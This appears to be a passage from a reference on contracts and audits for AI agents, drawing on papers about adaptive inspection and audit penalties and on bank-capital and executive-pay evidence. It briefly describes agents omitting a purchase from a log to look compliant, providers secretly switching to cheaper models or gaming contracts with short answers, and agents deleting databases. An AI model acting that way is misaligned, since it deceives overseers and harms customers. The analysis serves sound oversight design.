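Simple permission rules help with the third question. To check a $20 limit on each purchase, the auditor needs only the amounts. To check a rule against sending customer records to outsiders, the auditor needs the recipient of each message and the kind of data the agent had read before sending it. Nian and colleagues prove that if the log never records a detail the rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. A simple rule depends on fewer details, but the auditor still needs a complete and genuine record, since an agent that leaves a $30 purchase out of the log will appear to have kept within its limit.

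Existing systems seem far from this standard. Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier tools and frameworks and found none that covered all five dimensions. Tamper protection and context recording were the most neglected. They also report 617 security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings show only that the underlying software is insecure, since they don't measure the records directly.

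Better records don't have to slow agents down much. A program that checks every tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents that led to the call.

The evidence is limited. Nian and colleagues used only their own tools, and they examined open-source systems, so commercial agents may keep better or worse records. The researchers also don't say how high the minimum levels should be, and they haven't yet fully audited any deployed agent.

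## How much payoff is worth giving up for auditability?

The approximation ratios in earlier sections assume the principal sees the result for free. In practice someone has to run the tests or read the answer, and that cost comes out of the principal's payoff under any contract. If checking each result costs 2.9 in the three-action example, the principal's payoff falls from 3 to 0.1 under the best linear contract and from 3.5 to 0.6 under the optimal one, so the ratio rises from 1.17 to 6. Counting the cost of checking therefore makes a simple contract look worse compared with a complex one if both need the same amount of checking.

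### Paying for a second look

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of checking to the hidden-action model. The principal first gets a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for an inspection that reveals more. An adaptive contract states in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns without one and for each inspection result.

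In the simplest example, the provider can either do nothing useful, which is free, or spend 1 to produce a result worth 2. The principal can't tell whether the provider did the work without an inspection, which also costs 1. If the principal never inspects, the provider has no reason to work and the principal gets nothing. If it does inspect, it pays 1 to the provider and 1 for the inspection, which uses up the whole value of the result. The job would create welfare of 1 if the principal could trust the provider, but the principal can't keep any of it. If inspection were free, a linear contract paying the provider half the result's value would give the principal all of that welfare.

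Choosing which signals to inspect can be hard too. Saig and colleagues prove that finding an adaptive contract within any constant factor of the best one is NP-hard in general. In their proof, the provider has many possible shortcuts, and the principal can catch each one only by inspecting after one of two particular signals. The principal must find the smallest set of signals that covers every shortcut, a well-known hard problem. But a computer can find the best contract quickly if the provider has only a few models to choose from, so this result probably matters little to most firms.

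The best contract is sometimes very simple. Suppose the signal and the inspection are independent tests of the same model, and higher scores on each are always stronger evidence of a more expensive model. A principal that wants the most expensive model then needs to pay for at most one signal and one inspection result. For example, it might run a larger set of tests only on patches that pass a small first set, and pay only for those that pass both sets.

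### Rare inspection with huge payments

The principal could try to save money by inspecting at random. An example in the paper's appendix shows how much this can save. The provider has two free shortcuts, and doing the work properly costs it 1.

| | Passes the first check | Passes an inspection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut A | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Shortcut B | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Proper work | 60% | 60% | 1 |

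An inspection costs the principal 1. If the principal doesn't randomize inspections, it does best by inspecting every job that passes the first check and paying 16.67 if the job passes again. The expected payment is 6 and the expected inspection cost is 0.6.

Now suppose the principal inspects only one in a hundred of the jobs that pass the first check, and pays 1,667 for each success. The provider's expected pay from every action is the same as before, so it still does the work, but the expected inspection cost falls to 0.006. The principal can always save a little more by inspecting less often and paying more, so there is no best contract. The total cost approaches 6 but never reaches it.

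This would not work in practice. The provider would go unpaid on all but one job in 278, which even a slightly cautious company would refuse. Few customers could afford the payment when it came due. The principal also has no incentive to inspect when the time comes, because an inspection costs 1 and has a 60% chance of leaving it owing 1,667. The provider would therefore need to audit the principal, and it would have good evidence of a broken promise only after about 300 jobs had passed the first check without an inspection.

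Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that rule out these contracts. The first is that an inspection can never raise the payment, which suits code reviews that mostly find faults. The principal then inspects 62.5% of the jobs that pass the first check, at a total cost of 6.375. The second is that the principal can't commit to a rate of inspection, so it must be equally willing to inspect or not. It then inspects 52.5% of those jobs, at a total cost of 6.315. Under either restriction, random inspection saves only about 3% to 4% of the original 6.6.

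### Tests on questions and code

Saig and colleagues calculated adaptive contracts from three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts. The first signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. An inspection, in which a person compared the answer with one from GPT-4, cost $0.30. An answer was worth $2 to the principal if it won the comparison and nothing otherwise.

| Model | Provider's cost per answer | Answers of 250 characters or fewer | Average value per answer |
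|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.0003 | 21% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.0003 | 10% | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0047 | 11% | $1.08 |

Under the best contract, the principal pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The principal inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if it wins. The provider then runs GPT-4o, and the principal's payoff is $1.00, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract.

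The table shows where most of this gain comes from. GPT-4o is worth $0.20 more per answer than GPT-4o mini, so inspecting every answer for $0.30 would cost more than the better model adds. Inspecting only short answers lowers the average cost to about $0.03 per answer. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract did better in about 90% of the resamples, usually by between 1.5% and 21%.

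However, the contract looks easy to exploit. With GPT-4o, a short answer earns the provider 22 cents on average and a long one earns 3 cents, so the provider could tell the model to be brief. If short answers still won 46% of the time, the principal would pay 52 cents per answer, including inspections, for work worth 92 cents, and would keep 40 cents instead of $1.00. The calculation leaves this out because it covers only the provider's choice of model.

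The second experiment used coding tasks and six OpenAI models, the best of which was GPT-5. The principal first saw the results of two tests and could then pay to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to run the extra tests after two passes. As tests became more expensive, the best policy switched to running them after two failures, and finally to not running them at all. Running them after two failures costs much less because two failures are rarer. GPT-5 passes 65% of tests, so it passes both of the first two 42% of the time and fails both only 12% of the time.

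Saig and colleagues assume here that the principal always wants GPT-5. But GPT-5 mini passed 59.8% of the tests for about an eighth of the cost, and a principal that accepted it could have avoided most of the inspection problem.

### Audits and penalties

A principal can also spend less on audits by raising the penalty for a breach. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal that pays people according to what they report about themselves. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The principal announces how often it will audit each kind of report and penalizes anyone it catches lying.

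To hold the expected gain from a false report down to *u*, the principal must audit that report with probability

(payment for the report − *u*) / penalty.

Suppose a firm pays providers 10 per job if they report using a large model and 4 if they report using a small one. A provider with a small model has no reason to lie if a false report earns it at most 4 on average. To ensure this, the firm has to audit 30% of the jobs billed at 10 if the penalty is 20, but only 10% if the penalty is 60. If an audit costs 2, the higher penalty cuts the average auditing cost from 0.6 to 0.2 per job billed at 10. Under limited liability, however, the firm can only withhold the payment of 10, so it has to audit 60% of these jobs, at an average cost of 1.2 per job. These results don't depend on whether the payment rule is simple.

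Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never lowers the principal's payoff, even if the agents coordinate on the behaviour worst for the principal. In the earlier game between a solver and an auditor, a higher penalty only led the auditor to check less. In Das and colleagues' model, the principal commits to an audit rate in advance, so a higher penalty can deter more false reports.

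The model assumes that an audit never accuses an honest agent, but statistical tests for substituted models sometimes do. If a test wrongly accused 5% of honest providers, honest providers would lose an average of 0.3 per job under either of the first two penalties. They would pay the higher penalty less often, but it would be three times as large, and a small provider might not survive it.

They also find that, under certain conditions, the principal does at least as well with a simple policy of fixing audit rates in advance as it does by waiting for all the reports and setting rates according to the overall pattern. One condition is that no single agent can noticeably change the pattern. Fixed rates are also much easier for an outsider to verify.

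### A break-even rule

This reference offers the following rule as an illustration; it isn't a published result. With all quantities measured per task, choose the simple scheme if

payoff given up < audit cost saved + (fall in undetected breaches × loss from each breach).

In the three-action example, the linear contract gives up 0.5 in payoff. Suppose, using invented figures, that it saves 0.1 in audit costs and reduces undetected breaches from 5% of tasks to 3%. The better choice then depends on how much damage a breach does.

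| Loss from each undetected breach | Benefit of the linear contract | Payoff given up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | Optimal contract |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.5 | Optimal contract |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 100 | 2.10 | 0.5 | Linear contract |

The best result in this example is worth 7, so a breach must cost nearly three times that before the linear contract is worth choosing.

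Even these assumptions are probably generous to the linear contract. A secret switch to a cheaper model is just as hard to detect under either contract, so the fall is zero for that breach, and no loss, however large, would justify giving up 0.5. Simplicity is more likely to prevent mistakes in applying the terms, but an overpayment can't cost more than 3, the most the optimal contract ever pays. If audits cost the same under both contracts, simplicity would have to prevent such mistakes in at least one task in six to make up for the 0.5.

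Very large losses come mostly from actions such as leaking customer records or deleting a database. Paying an agent a share of the result does little to prevent these actions, but a simple permission rule can prevent some of them. Suppose a rule that keeps an agent out of the live database blocks one in fifty useful fixes, each worth $200. The rule then costs an average of $4 per fix. If a deleted database costs $100,000, the rule is worthwhile when it prevents more than one deletion per 25,000 fixes. I therefore expect simplicity to be worth more in permission rules than in payment rules.

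The payoff given up is also uncertain. In the earlier case where the principal misjudged the small model, the linear contract left the principal 0.71 better off than the supposedly optimal one. If the chance of that mistake is above about 41%, the linear contract gives the principal a higher payoff on average, so the principal should choose it even if it doesn't help the audit.

The payoff a firm gives up also depends on which simple contract it chooses. In the six-outcome example, it gives up 0.94 with the best linear contract but only 0.06 with the threshold contract. Under the optimal contract, the firm overpays by 3.78 each time it rates a fix worth 4.9 as worth 5. If it makes this mistake on more than about 4% of the fixes worth 4.9, it does better with the threshold contract.

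The fall in undetected breaches is the hardest number to estimate. A firm can do so only by auditing a sample of tasks much more thoroughly than usual. If the simple scheme halves the rate from two breaches per thousand tasks to one, the firm would need to audit about 23,500 tasks under each scheme to detect the difference reliably. When breaches are rare and serious, the firm will have to rely mostly on judgement to choose between the schemes.

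### Simple and complex rules for banks

Bank regulation is a rare case where simple and complex rules can be compared by their measured outcomes. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The simple measure is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. The more complex risk-weighted ratio counts risky assets more heavily, and large banks may use their own models to set the weights. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Madouros, then at the Bank of England, estimate that calculating the risk-weighted ratio for a large bank could involve several million parameters.

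They compared how well the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio predicted bank failure in the financial crisis. Among about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets, 37 failed or needed government help. Those 37 had had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different. Among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not.

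Haldane and Madouros suggest two explanations for the reversal. Complex rules may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. Or the leverage ratio may have lost its value in the United States because regulators there already limited it, and banks responded by buying riskier assets. The second explanation is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it.

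Later studies support parts of both findings. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) studied 76 large banks and found that the leverage ratio was the best single measure. It did as well as a combination of three measures unless the aim was to identify more than 80% of the failures, when the combination raised fewer false alarms. The risk-weighted ratio predicted better in North America, where regulators had limited the leverage ratio before the crisis, while the leverage ratio predicted better elsewhere. This fits Goodhart's law, though Buckmann and colleagues note that other regional differences could explain it.

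This is a reason to add a second simple measure to an AI agent's contract before turning to a complex formula. A customer might require a patch to pass its tests and then go a month without a reported fault. The comparison with banks has limits, because a measure that predicts which banks will fail may not give them a reason to be careful.

The case for simplicity also depends on how much data is available. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators to random samples of US banks. With 100 banks, it predicted failures worse than any one of the indicators, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. *Taking uncertainty seriously*, by Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, also finds that simple methods can do better when data are limited or extreme losses are fairly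 common. This argument is weaker for the ordinary results of a firm that buys thousands of bug fixes, because the firm has plenty of data on them. It applies fully to disasters such as a deleted database, which may happen once or never.

### How banks respond to the rules

Banks found ways around both kinds of rule. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German loans after regulators let banks use their own risk models. Banks systematically under-reported risk, especially when they had more to gain. In a working-paper version, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

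The evidence on the simple rule is mixed. Liberty Street Economics' *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020) compared 15 large US banks subject to a new leverage rule with 18 slightly smaller banks that were not. The covered banks moved into riskier securities when regulators settled the details in 2014, over three years before they had to comply, but they didn't make riskier loans. *Bank leverage limits and risk-taking in the mortgage market* (2021), however, found that covered banks took more risk on mortgages.

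*Leverage ratio and risk-taking* (Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena, 2023) found no increase in asset risk among the eight banking groups covered by a similar rule in Britain. These groups borrowed slightly less relative to their capital, and the price of insuring their debt against default fell compared with other banks'. Fatouh and colleagues suggest that low returns at the time may have made riskier assets less tempting, so the result might not hold when returns are higher.

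An AI provider paid according to its own estimates of cost or difficulty can misreport them, as the German banks did. If it is paid on one simple measure instead, it can cut quality where nobody measures it. Cutting quality may be easier to audit than misreporting. The US researchers could detect similar behavior by comparing the average riskiness of two groups' securities, while the study of German banks needed records of individual loans.

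Regulators may also choose a simple rule for reasons other than accuracy. Walker (2026), in *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*, reports that 348 more US community banks can now choose to meet only a leverage requirement, while 60 remain excluded. The newly eligible banks resemble the small banks for which Haldane and Madouros found the leverage ratio least informative. But a small bank's failure does limited damage, and a simpler rule saves the bank paperwork every year, so the break-even rule could still favour simplicity.

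### Complicated pay for executives

Executive pay is closer to the contracts in this reference because it rewards an agent for measured results. In *Complexity of CEO Compensation Packages*, Albuquerque, Carter and colleagues (2024) scored the complexity of chief executives' pay at 1,307 US firms by counting the types of pay, performance measures, time periods and kinds of target. The average score, weighted by each part's share of the pay, rose from 2.98 in 2006 to 6.10 in 2019.

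Firms with more complex pay later earned a lower return on assets. Each extra point of complexity was associated with a return about 0.09 percentage points lower the next year, so an average-sized rise in complexity would be associated with a return about 0.28 points lower, compared with an average return of 5%. The link with share prices was weaker. Albuquerque and colleagues warn that these results don't prove that complexity caused the poorer performance, since firms that are hard to run may also need complicated contracts.

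Two other studies make stronger claims. *Do Informative Stock Prices Simplify Executive Compensation?* (Bennett, Garvey and colleagues, 2019) concludes that complex executive pay leads to excess pay and a lower return on assets. *Executive Compensation Complexity and Firm Performance* (2024) reports that this complexity harms accounting results, market performance, and environmental and social measures, but that chief executives who think in more complex ways cope with it better.

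How much of this applies to AI agents depends on why complex pay might do harm. If executives have too many targets to keep track of, the problem should be smaller for a provider that can calculate the payment for every possible result. But the targets may also conflict. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the link between complex pay and poor performance was weaker when a firm's measures tended to move together, as we would expect if conflict were part of the problem. Being able to calculate every payment doesn't remove that conflict, and a capable agent may be quicker to pursue the easiest target and neglect the rest.

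Some evidence also favours more detailed contracts. Bettis, Bizjak and colleagues (2010) studied 983 share awards that executives received in full, or received sooner, only if the firm met a performance goal. Firms that used these awards had significantly better operating results afterwards than comparable firms. This doesn't prove that the awards caused the better results either, but it suggests that an extra condition can be worth having if it sets a meaningful goal.

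Very simple goals have their own weakness, because they can tempt people to push results just past the threshold. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2015) found that far more firms just beat their pay goals than just missed them, especially when pay depended on a single goal. The earlier contract that pays a fixed sum for 14 passes in 25 tasks creates the same temptation. An auditor can easily look for this by counting how many of the provider's records show exactly 14 passes and how many show 13.
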